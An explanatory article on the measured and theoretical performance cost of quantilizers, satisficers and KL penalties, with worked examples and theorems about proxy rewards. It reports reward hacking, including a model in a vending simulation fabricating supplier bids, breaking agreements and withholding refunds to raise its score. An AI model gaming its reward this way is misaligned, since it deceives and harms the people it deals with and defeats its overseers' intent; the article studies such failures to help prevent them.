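# The measured performance cost of quantilizers, KL penalties and other mild-optimization designs

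## What mild optimization is and what its cost means

Mild optimization means deliberately limiting how hard an AI agent pursues a goal, so that it scores well without seeking the highest score it could reach. A maximizer, by contrast, always takes the option with the highest expected score. AI safety researchers proposed milder agents because scores usually measure what people want imperfectly, and an option can rank first simply because its score is wrong. Passing over the top option has a performance cost, and the size of that cost affects whether anyone would build or buy such an agent.

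### Four agents and a thousand sales plans

Suppose a company has 1,000 possible sales plans and a program that forecasts the profit from each. The forecasts rise in even steps from $1,000 to $1 million. Left to themselves, the company's sales staff would be equally likely to pick any plan, which gives an average forecast of $500,500. A policy is a rule that gives each option a probability, and the staff's ordinary behaviour is the reference policy (papers also call it the base distribution or anchor policy). In work on language models, the reference policy is usually an earlier version of the same model.

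The maximizer takes the $1 million plan. A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a set target, called its aspiration level. If the target is $900,000, 101 plans qualify, and a satisficer that looks at plans in random order and stops at the first one that qualifies gets $950,000 on average. It can still end up with the top plan, but it doesn't keep searching for it once it finds another that qualifies.

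A quantilizer ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, with each option's chance proportional to its probability under the reference policy. With q = 0.1 it picks one of the best 100 plans, and the chosen plan's forecast averages $950,500. With q = 0.01 it picks one of the best ten, and the average is $995,500. With q = 1 it chooses as the sales staff would, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer. The top fraction is a share of the reference policy's probability, so a plan the staff would almost never choose takes up almost none of it, however good its forecast.

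The fourth agent may choose any probabilities it likes but pays for moving away from the staff's habits. The usual measure of that movement is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For an agent's policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)],

summed over the options a. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Take two options, selling by email and selling by phone. The staff use each half the time, and the agent chooses email 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, about 0.37 nats. An agent that always chose email would be at ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Had the staff used email only 1% of the time, always choosing it would put the agent at ln 100, about 4.6 nats, and had they never used it the divergence would be infinite.

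A KL penalty deducts β times this divergence from the reward, so a larger β discourages divergence more strongly. An agent trained with this penalty is called KL-regularized. In the sales-plan example, if β is $20,000 per nat, the maximizer diverges from the staff by 6.9 nats and has about $862,000 left after the deduction. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 diverges by only 2.3 nats and has about $904,000 left. The best policy under this penalty chooses plans with probabilities that fall off exponentially as the forecast drops. Its average forecast is about $980,500, which leaves about $922,000 after the deduction.

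### Where the idea came from

The satisficer comes from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon wrote that he knew of no evidence that people facing complex choices do, or could do, the computations that the classical theory of rationality demands. He proposed a simpler pay-off with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. His example was a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon anticipated the objection that a rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his answers was that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also tried the method on two chess positions. Looking sixteen moves ahead allows roughly 10²⁴ variations, but when he searched for a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100.

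Simon's reasons for stopping early had to do with effort. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper because she worried that a powerful agent may pursue a goal that leaves out something its operators care about. Her abstract gives the example of a maximizer told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing and acknowledges that agents limited to ordinary strategies lose some of the benefits of smarter-than-human systems along with some of the risks. In return, a quantilizer's expected harm is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times that of the reference policy.

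### The score and the thing wanted

The profit forecast is a proxy reward, the score the agent is given to pursue. True performance is how well the agent achieves what the company's owners wanted, and it must be measured separately. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, writes Ĵ(π) for a policy's average proxy reward and J(π) for its average true reward, and asks researchers to report both. He also points out that the "true" reward in an experiment is an idealization. It is usually an independent set of tests, an expert's review or a second, better scoring model, and a study should say which it uses. The gap between proxy and true reward can be small when the reward is checkable, meaning that a rule computes it, for example by comparing a maths answer with the key. Even then, a program can pass the visible tests and still waste memory or time that the tests don't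 measure.

A simulated business shows how far a high score can be from good conduct. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, has models run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record mean final balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. The headline score in the second version of this benchmark is the agent's money at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so withholding a refund raises the score.

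Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower true performance or leave it unchanged. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that hardly any pair of genuinely different reward functions meets this condition when every randomized policy is allowed.

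In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define hacking relative to the reference policy. A score is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy produces, and an agent optimized for that proxy is hacking if it ends up with less true reward than the reference policy had. In their traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed, the true goal is short commutes, and the two are correlated among ordinary drivers. The optimized car stops on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows fast while everyone behind the car waits indefinitely. This definition is more forgiving than the broader one above, because it doesn't count an agent as hacking if it exploits the score but still does slightly better than ordinary drivers.

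Language-model agents can show the same split with no training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned small grid puzzles into text. Each puzzle has an observed reward and a hidden one that also counts safety. In a puzzle where the shortest path crosses a hazardous area, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one, both out of roughly 40. Training smaller models directly on the observed reward widened the gap.

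### Three costs that are easy to confuse

"Performance cost" in this literature can mean lower proxy reward, lower true performance, or slower and more expensive training. Lower proxy reward is almost guaranteed, because a maximizer has the highest proxy reward by definition and a mild agent choosing from the same options can at best match it. But the mild agent can have higher true performance than the maximizer.

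*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a language model that can give three answers to a prompt. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward mixes quality with a spurious feature that is strong in the third answer, so the proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reference policy gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time, so the proxy looks informative in ordinary use. The maximizer always gives the third answer. The other rows of the table follow from the definitions above.

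| Policy | Proxy reward | True performance | Cost in proxy reward | Cost in true performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0.640 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.880 | 0.019 | −0.480 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.046 | −0.424 |
| Reference policy | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.088 | −0.343 |

The quantilizer gets 3% less proxy reward but more than doubles true performance, so it has a performance cost only when measured by the proxy.

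The result depends on the bad answer being rare. If the reference probabilities of the second and third answers are swapped, so that the model already gives the third 49% of the time, the same quantilizer gives it 98% of the time and its true performance is 0.41. Mildness then has almost no benefit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that reducing optimization pressure does not fix an unreliable reward. When the proxy ranks every option correctly, mildness only lowers performance. If the profit forecasts in the sales example are exact, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 costs the company $49,500 in profit.

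Training effort is a separate matter, and mild optimization can raise or lower it. A KL penalty requires the trainer to compute how likely each sampled answer is under both the reference model and the model in training. A quantilizer that works by sampling from its reference policy needs on the order of 1/q samples for each decision. A satisficer may save effort, as Simon intended. In the sales example, it examines about ten plans on average before it finds one worth $900,000, while the maximizer has to examine all thousand.

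Writers on competitiveness make similar distinctions. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates how well a system performs from what it costs and when it arrives. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax on making a model safer into lost performance, development expense and delay. It suggests expressing lost performance in money by asking how much extra computing at the time of use would recover it. One way to use that computing is best-of-n, which means sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. A model that always needs best-of-2 to catch up has a 100% tax. The conversion is useful to buyers, but it assumes that the score tracks what they want. In the three-answer example, more sampling against the same proxy would only find the bad answer more often.

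### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To measure how much mild optimization reduces performance, a researcher would keep the model, task, proxy reward and amount of compute fixed and vary only the optimization pressure, which is set by q, β or the aspiration level. Wahi sets similar requirements for comparing optimization methods and adds that, for agents, the environment and available actions must also stay fixed. The researcher also needs to report proxy reward and true reward on their own scales, because the difference between them changes with the proxy's units and so cannot rank unrelated benchmarks. Reporting results across the whole range of β also helps, since a single value can make the KL penalty look better or worse than it is, depending on how well the value was chosen.

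Laidlaw and colleagues come fairly close to this standard. In one experiment, they trained a small language model on a proxy reward learned from human preferences, with and without a KL penalty (they write λ for β), and used the scores of a larger, more robust reward model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, so the cost in true performance was −7.65. They chose the best penalty from nine strengths by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally cannot do. The three weakest penalties scored between 8.8 and 9.5, about the same as no penalty. In the paper's other environments, the researchers tuned the training settings partly to ensure that hacking would occur without a penalty. That is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it gives little evidence about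 how often an unpenalized agent would go wrong.

Many studies use a different baseline. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* compares an aligned model with an unaligned pretrained one, and reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, over base models of similar size. This comparison includes the effects of human demonstrations and feedback as well as any KL penalty, so it can't be used to measure how much the penalty alone reduces performance.

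The same design can show a gain or a loss in performance depending on the baseline. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, the agent with the usual KL penalty reached a true reward of −1.33, in thousands, where higher is better. That is a gain of 56.05 over the unpenalized agent, which scored −57.38, but a loss of 0.40 against an agent trained directly on the true reward, which scored −0.93. In their pandemic simulator, the penalized agent scored −12.20, far above the unpenalized agent's −29.57 but barely above the reference policy's −12.26, while training on the true reward reached −2.65.

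## What quantilizers and satisficers give up in theory

According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), quantilizers and satisficers are likely to have "a significant performance cost" because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly, so they are probably not cost-effective safety measures. The mathematics supports the prediction of a significant performance loss for long tasks, and for tasks where a few options are far better than the rest. Where scores have a ceiling, the loss can be tiny.

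### The cap on each option

A q-quantilizer ranks the options by proxy reward and assigns probabilities from the top down. Each option gets π₀(a)/q, its reference probability divided by q, until the total reaches 1. The option that would push the total past 1 gets only what is left, and every option below it gets zero. For example, suppose q is 0.2 and four options, from best to worst, have reference probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. The best option gets 25% and the next gets 50%. The third would get 125%, so it gets only the remaining 25%, and the fourth gets zero.

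It follows that no option becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the reference policy. Taylor's limit on harm takes one more line. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing option a, and c(a) is the harm that option does, which is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [π₀(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ π₀(a) c(a).

Nobody needs to know which options are harmful for this limit to hold.

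Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same protection gets a higher average score. Suppose an agent must keep its expected harm within 1/q times the reference policy's, whatever the harm turns out to be. If all the harm comes from a single plan that the sales staff choose 1% of the time, then with q = 0.1 the agent can choose that plan at most 10% of the time. Any plan might be the harmful one, so the agent can choose each plan a with probability at most π₀(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score under those caps because it gives the best plan as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

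So a quantilizer gives up as little proxy reward as possible for this guarantee. A designer who knows more about the harm can give up less. For example, if only plans that involve cold calling can do damage, she can ban those and maximize over the rest. A policy limited only in its KL divergence can also score higher than a quantilizer with the same divergence, but it may make individual options far more than 1/q times as likely as they are under the base distribution.

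### How the spread of scores sets the price

The 1,000 sales plans make the quantilizer look better than it otherwise would because their forecasts were evenly spaced and capped at $1 million. If the forecasts instead follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) under the reference policy, with a mean of $500,000 and a standard deviation of $100,000, the average of the top fraction q is φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean. Here z is the cut-off that leaves a fraction q above it, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. For q = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the average is 1.76, 2.67 and 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, or about $676,000, $767,000 and $837,000. Cutting q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.91 standard deviations and cutting it again to 0.001 adds 0.70, while the limit on harm grows tenfold each time.

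A bell curve has no highest value, so a maximizer's score depends on how many plans it can examine. The best of a million plans drawn from this curve averages 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, or $986,000. The table gives each quantilizer's average as a share of the best of a million, for three score distributions. The long-upper-tail case is a Pareto distribution in which a score twice as high is four times as rare.

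| q | Limit on harm, relative to reference policy | Even spread up to a ceiling | Bell curve | Long upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 95% | 68% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 99.5% | 78% | 1.1% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 99.95% | 85% | 3.6% |

In the long-tailed case, the quantilizer with q = 0.001 averages 32 times the reference policy's mean, while the best of a million averages 886 times the mean. The bell-curve column depends on where zero lies. If the reference policy's mean were zero, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would keep only 36% of the best-of-a-million average.

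How much a mild agent gives up varies a great deal from one line of work to another, even at the same q. Scores on a maths exam are capped at full marks. Venture capital returns are closer to long-tailed, because a handful of start-ups bring in most of the money, and a fund that picked at random from the best tenth of its prospects would usually miss them.

All of these losses are in proxy reward. Whether true performance also falls depends on the errors in the proxy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats a proxy as true quality plus an error. If the errors are independent of quality and very large ones are rare enough, stricter selection keeps raising true quality. For example, if quality and error follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the top 10%, 1% and 0.1% by proxy score average 0.78, 1.19 and 1.51 in true quality, so milder selection also lowers true performance.

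The paper also has an example in which the errors depend on quality. Options within one standard deviation of average quality have errors with a variance of 4, and all other options have no error. The highest scores then go mostly to middling options with large positive errors. The top 10% by score averages 0.47 in true quality, the top 1% averages 0.34, the top 0.1% averages 0.42, and the top one in a million averages about 0.6. (The paper gives the limit under ever stricter selection as zero, but it works out to one, the upper edge of the middling range.) A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives up very little true quality here, and it beats one with q = 0.01.

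*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar, more general result. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy will cause a catastrophe. But for any amount of information, there is a proxy that improves on present-day performance if a soft constraint keeps the agent close enough to a starting distribution. The theorem establishes that such a proxy exists but doesn't quantify the improvement.

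### Hidden harms and hidden benefits

Taylor derives the harm limit by assuming that whatever the designers left out of the goal can only make things worse. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops that assumption. He writes true performance as U + I, where U is the proxy reward and I is the unwritten part of the goal. The reference policy comes from human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that I averages at least −k under it. This means a good teacher may leave things out of the written goal but must get them roughly right when demonstrating. He compares strategies by their worst-case performance over every I that meets this condition.

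**The hidden part has an upper limit.** If I can never exceed c, a quantilizer's true performance is at least

(its average U) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q,

and for a suitable q no other strategy has a better guarantee. Take the evenly spaced sales plans again, with k = $5,000 and c = 0. The quantilizer's average forecast is $1,000,500 − $500,000q, so its guarantee is $1,000,500 − $500,000q − $5,000/q. This peaks at q = 0.1, where the company is sure of at least $900,500 on average. Copying the staff guarantees $495,500, and q = 0.01 happens to guarantee exactly the same. The maximizer always takes a plan that the staff choose once in a thousand times, so the hidden harm in that plan could be as much as $5 million, for a net loss of $4 million.

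The best q in this example is the square root of k/$500,000, where k is the staff's average hidden loss. If k is $50, the best q is 0.01. Once k reaches $500,000, the best q is 1, which means the company should copy the staff.

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. If c, the largest hidden benefit a plan can have, is $10,000 rather than zero, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees only $810,500. The staff's average of −$5,000 could then include larger harms in the top plans, offset by unrecorded benefits in the plans that the quantilizer drops. MIRI mentions a related weakness, which is that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

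Suppose that the hidden part, I, can never fall below −c but has no upper limit. The maximizer is then guaranteed its top score minus c, and an agent that copies the reference policy is guaranteed its average score minus k. Carey proves that no agent in between can guarantee more than the better of these two. If c is $300,000, the maximizer is guaranteed $700,000, while the quantilizer with q = 0.1 is guaranteed $650,500. If c is $600,000, copying the staff is best, with a guarantee of $495,500. The quantilizer does worse because all the plans it favours could be as bad as possible while the plans it rejects are good enough to keep the staff's average acceptable.

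If the hidden part has no limits, only exact imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee. Any other strategy makes some option more likely than it was for the demonstrators and another less likely. If the first option carried an enormous harm and the second a matching benefit, the two would cancel out for the demonstrators but not for the agent.

Open-ended work with effects far into the future probably belongs in this last case. For many commercial tasks, a contract or an insurer limits the possible damage, which favours the maximizer. Carey's theorems don't cover a hidden part with limits on both sides, but the guarantees are easy to calculate. If I lies between −$80,000 and zero, the maximizer is guaranteed at least $920,000, compared with $900,500 for the quantilizer with q = 0.1. A quantilizer is worth using when rare harms could be very large compared with the average harm. These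 guarantees describe worst cases, and an agent without one may still do well. In Carey's small experiments, quantilizers beat maximizers even on tasks where the theory gave no guarantee.

### Long tasks

A quantilizer can multiply the reference policy's chance of success by at most 1/q. This is often sufficient for short tasks. If people steering a robot by joystick make coffee on half their attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 that copies their better attempts could succeed every time. If the reference policy were random motor commands instead, q would have to be extremely small for the robot to do anything useful.

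Long tasks are harder because small chances of error compound. If a job requires one particular sequence of 50 steps, and the reference policy gets each step right with probability 0.9, it completes the job with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans can therefore succeed at most about 5% of the time with q = 0.1, and about half the time with q = 0.01. With q = 0.005 it could succeed every time, but its expected harm could be 200 times the reference policy's.

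If the reference policy gets each step of a 50-step job right only half the time, it completes the job with probability 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 then has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of completing it. Making q small enough for the quantilizer to finish the job would allow about 10¹⁵ times the reference policy's harm, which is too loose a guarantee to be useful.

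The same arithmetic gives the longest job a quantilizer can complete reliably. With q = 0.01, that is 6 steps if the reference policy gets each step right 50% of the time, 43 steps at 90% and 458 steps at 99%. Improving the reference policy from 90% to 99% extends the longest job about as much as cutting q from 0.01 to 10⁻²⁰. A large part of a quantilizer's performance on long jobs therefore has to come from its reference policy.

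One response is to quantilize each step separately. Suppose the job is 50 unrelated trades, each with a right choice that the reference policy makes half the time. With q = 0.5 at every trade, the agent always chooses correctly. If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each trade, it can at most double. But some harms come from combinations of trades. An agent's sequence of buy and sell orders could spell out a computer program that another machine records and then runs. No single order is dangerous, and the reference policy would almost never produce that sequence by chance. For harm of this kind, quantilizing 50 steps at q = 0.5 guarantees only the 10¹⁵ limit. This is why Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI reports.

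Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, works with a version of quantilization for tasks in which each action changes the situation. The task has a finite set of states, and the current state and action fix the odds of the next state. Each state may carry an unknown penalty. A "quantilal" policy has the best worst-case result, which means that it maximizes

(average reward) − η × max over s of Z(s)/Z₀(s).

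Z(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with earlier time counting for more, and Z₀(s) is the same share for the reference policy. The number η sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The penalty applies when the agent visits a state more often than the reference policy does, regardless of how unusual its overall plan is.

Kosoy's version greatly reduces the ratio for the 50 trades. The reference policy makes the right choice at any given trade half the time, so an agent that always makes it has a ratio of 2. But if a single mistake ends the job, the reference policy almost never reaches the final state, and the ratio for an agent that always does is again about 10¹⁵. Kosoy's version therefore helps with long tasks made of familiar situations, but not with tasks the reference policy hardly ever finishes. It also assumes that harm depends on single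 states, so it doesn't cover the program hidden in the trading orders.

In theory, quantilizing is not a fundamentally harder computational problem than maximizing. Kosoy shows that an algorithm can find an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time, so the work grows as a power of the task's size rather than exponentially. Ordinary maximization in such tasks also takes polynomial time. However, the algorithm needs a full description of the states and the probabilities of moving between them, which is available for few real tasks.

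### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with few choices?

The LessWrong forum's index page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A 2021 post listed there argues that a quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a maximizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so ten bits can single out one option among 1,024. On this view, an agent gets about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1, 6.6 at q = 0.01, and 10 at q = 0.001.

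If the values of options drawn from the reference policy follow a bell curve, a maximizer that takes the best of 1/q draws does slightly worse than the matching quantilizer. With 10, 100 and 1,000 draws, the maximizer averages 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while the quantilizers average 1.76, 2.67 and 3.37. Doubling the number of draws, which adds one bit, raises the maximizer's averages to 1.87, 2.75 and 3.44, slightly above the quantilizers', so the claim about performance is right to within one bit here. The limit on harm also carries over. The maximizer can only take an option that it draws, so choosing from ten draws makes no option more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

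The argument also shows why long tasks are hard for a quantilizer. If each of 50 steps has a 50% chance of success, getting them all right takes 50 bits of selection, and q = 0.001 supplies only about ten. If each step has a 90% chance, the task takes 7.6 bits, which q = 0.001 can supply.

The post goes too far in concluding that quantilizers are a failure because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with the idea. The general form of the argument assumes a reference policy that spreads its probability over all possible strategies, so that any strategy with a short description is reasonably likely. Ten bits might then be enough to specify a short and dangerous program. A reference policy based on human behaviour gives almost no probability to things that people never do, however short their description. Ten bits of choice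 among plans that the sales staff might propose therefore doesn't carry the same risk as ten bits among arbitrary programs. The two agents perform about equally well, but their safety depends on the options they choose from.

### Satisficers and a rising optimum

A satisficer that stops at the first acceptable option may only just reach its target, so the most proxy reward it can lose is the difference between the target and the optimum. With the $900,000 target in the sales example, it can lose up to $100,000, and a random search loses $50,000 on average. In some designs, the reward stops increasing at the target, so the agent has no reason to exceed $900,000 and may usually lose the full $100,000.

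A satisficer that draws plans from the reference policy until one qualifies is a quantilizer with q equal to the share of plans that qualify, here 10.1%, so it has the same limit on harm. A satisficer that searches in some other order still scores lower than a maximizer but lacks that protection. It might build a maximizer, since delegating to one is an effective way to reach a target. MIRI points out that a quantilizer can avoid this if its reference policy makes such delegation very unlikely.

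The target matters most when the optimum moves. Suppose rivals develop better sales methods and the company's own staff learn them, so that forecasts are now spread evenly up to $2 million. A satisficer that still aims for $900,000 can now fall up to $1.1 million short of the optimum. With random search it averages $1.45 million, which is 27.5% below the optimum, compared with 5% before. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages about $1.9 million and is still only 5% below, because its cut-off rises with the staff's plans. If the staff don't learn the new methods, the quantilizer stays at $950,500, less than half of what a rival can now earn.

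The obvious remedy is to raise the target. Simon let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory options were easy to find. A designer could also define the target relative to the optimum, for example by accepting any plan within 10% of the best one. This caps the loss of score at 10% but lets the limit on harm vary, whereas a quantilizer fixes the limit on harm and lets the loss of score vary. In the bell-curve example, 90% of the best of a million is about $888,000, and only one plan in 19,000 reaches it. Even if the agent draws its plans from the reference policy, its expected harm could be 19,000 times the staff's. Each time rivals find something better, the target rises, the reference policy produces fewer plans that qualify, and the limit loosens further.

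## What a KL penalty gives up in theory

In theory, an agent under a KL penalty loses very little performance on tasks that the reference policy occasionally solves, but almost all of it on tasks that the reference policy hardly ever solves. The penalty has neither a quantilizer's cut-off nor a satisficer's target.

### The best policy under a penalty

The agent picks probabilities π(a) to maximize

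Σ π(a) R(a) − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)],

where R(a) is the proxy reward for option a. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one option to another can't raise this total. The gain from adding a little probability to an option, R(a) − β ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β, must therefore be equal for all options. Rearranging gives

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z,

where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads it as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

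Each extra β of reward multiplies an option's probability by e, about 2.7. In the sales example, β is $20,000, so the agent is 2.7 times as likely to choose a plan whose forecast is $20,000 higher. It picks the top plan 4.9% of the time, 49 times as often as the staff do.

A short argument limits how much proxy reward the agent can lose. Let p be the reference policy's probability of choosing a best option. An agent that always chose a best option, but otherwise kept the reference policy's proportions, would earn the maximum reward at a divergence of ln(1/p). After the deduction it would have the maximum minus β ln(1/p). The optimal policy has at least as much after its own deduction, and that deduction is never negative, so its average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

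β ln(1/p).

Because the limit is logarithmic in p, each tenfold drop in p raises it by only 2.3β. In the sales example, the limit is $20,000 × ln 1,000, or about $138,000, while the actual loss is $19,500. The limit is loose here because it doesn't account for plans that are nearly as good as the best one.

### When answers are right or wrong

With a checkable reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss has an exact formula. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the probability of each right answer by e^(1/β) before normalizing. Its success rate is

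p e^(1/β) / [p e^(1/β) + 1 − p].

The KL penalty lets the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A model that succeeds 1% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 99 and can reach odds of about 222 to 1, a success rate of 99.6%.

| Reference policy's success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
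|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% | 95.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

An unpenalized agent would reach 100% in every row. The performance loss at β = 0.1 is therefore negligible for tasks the reference policy gets right once in a thousand tries, and nearly total for those it gets right once in a million. The success rate passes 50% when p is about e^(−1/β), which is one in 22,000 at β = 0.1. Halving β squares the factor e^(1/β), so a modest cut in the penalty lets the agent achieve far rarer successes.

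Long tasks can fall on either side of this line, depending on how reliably the reference policy gets each step right. In the 50-step job from the quantilizer discussion, with β = 0.1, the penalized agent succeeds 99% of the time if the reference policy gets each step right 90% of the time. If that per-step rate is only 50%, the agent succeeds about twice in 100 billion attempts. To succeed half the time in that case, the agent would need a β of about 0.029.

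At these high success rates, the penalty constrains the model only loosely. For rewards between 0 and 1, e^(1/β) is also the largest factor by which the penalty lets any single answer's probability grow. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/22,000.

### Against a quantilizer at equal divergence

A quantilizer makes the top fraction q of options 1/q times as likely, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. If scores under the reference policy are normally distributed, the KL penalty's exponential weighting shifts the curve upward without changing its shape. A shift of d standard deviations has a divergence of d²/2, so the average score rises by √(2·KL) standard deviations.

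| Divergence (nats) | Matching q | Quantilizer's gain | KL-regularized agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.76 | 2.15 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 2.67 | 3.03 |
| 6.9 | 0.001 | 3.37 | 3.72 |

With the bell-curve sales forecasts, at a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, the KL-regularized agent averages about $715,000 and the quantilizer about $676,000. No policy with the same divergence can do better than the KL-regularized agent. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that no training algorithm can raise the average of bell-curve scores by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations.

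The KL-penalized agent scores higher than the quantilizer but has a weaker guarantee. At 2.3 nats, it is about 3,400 times as likely as the staff to choose a plan that scores at the level of the best in a million, while the quantilizer is ten times as likely. If the staff do something disastrous once in a million decisions, the quantilizer does it at most once in 100,000. An agent constrained only by a limit of 2.3 nats could do it 20% of the time if that action had a high enough score.

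A theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues translates this into true performance. It uses the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1, which grows much faster than KL divergence when an agent favours rare options. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy, then, with both gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a χ² of 9, so the theorem guarantees that its true performance is no more than 0.06 standard deviations below the reference policy's. The KL-regularized agent with the same KL divergence of 2.3 nats has a χ² of 99, and in the worst case the theorem allows, its true performance is 4.8 standard deviations below the reference policy's. If the two rewards jointly follow a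 bell curve, however, the KL-regularized agent gains 1.72 standard deviations of true performance and the quantilizer gains 1.40.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger. Their construction gives a tiny probability to options with enormous scores.

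This takes little divergence under the long-tailed distribution from the quantilizer comparison, where a score twice as high is four times as rare. Let the lowest score be 1, so that the average is 2. Suppose an agent copies the reference policy 99% of the time and picks from options scoring above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average score rises to about 22, but its divergence is only 0.08 nats. If it instead picks from options scoring above a million 0.001% of the time, the average is again about 22 and the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. If the enormous scores are all errors, the agent has 11 times the reference policy's proxy reward and almost exactly the same true performance. Under a penalty, Z is infinite for such a distribution, so there is no best policy.

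A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can't use this trick, because it can choose options above 1,000 at most once in 100,000 decisions, ten times the reference policy's rate. But lowering q eventually causes a related problem. The paper also proves that if an agent accepts only options above some score, and errors have a much heavier tail than true quality, then raising the cut-off without limit returns average true quality to its level with no cut-off.

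Whether this matters in practice depends on the reward models that score answers in language-model training. The same researchers examined two. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model looked close to a bell curve, and scores for 30,000 random strings of text showed at most ambiguous signs of heavy tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The objection is therefore more a warning about future rewards than a description of these models. Even light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety if they depend on quality, as in the paper's example of middling options with large errors.

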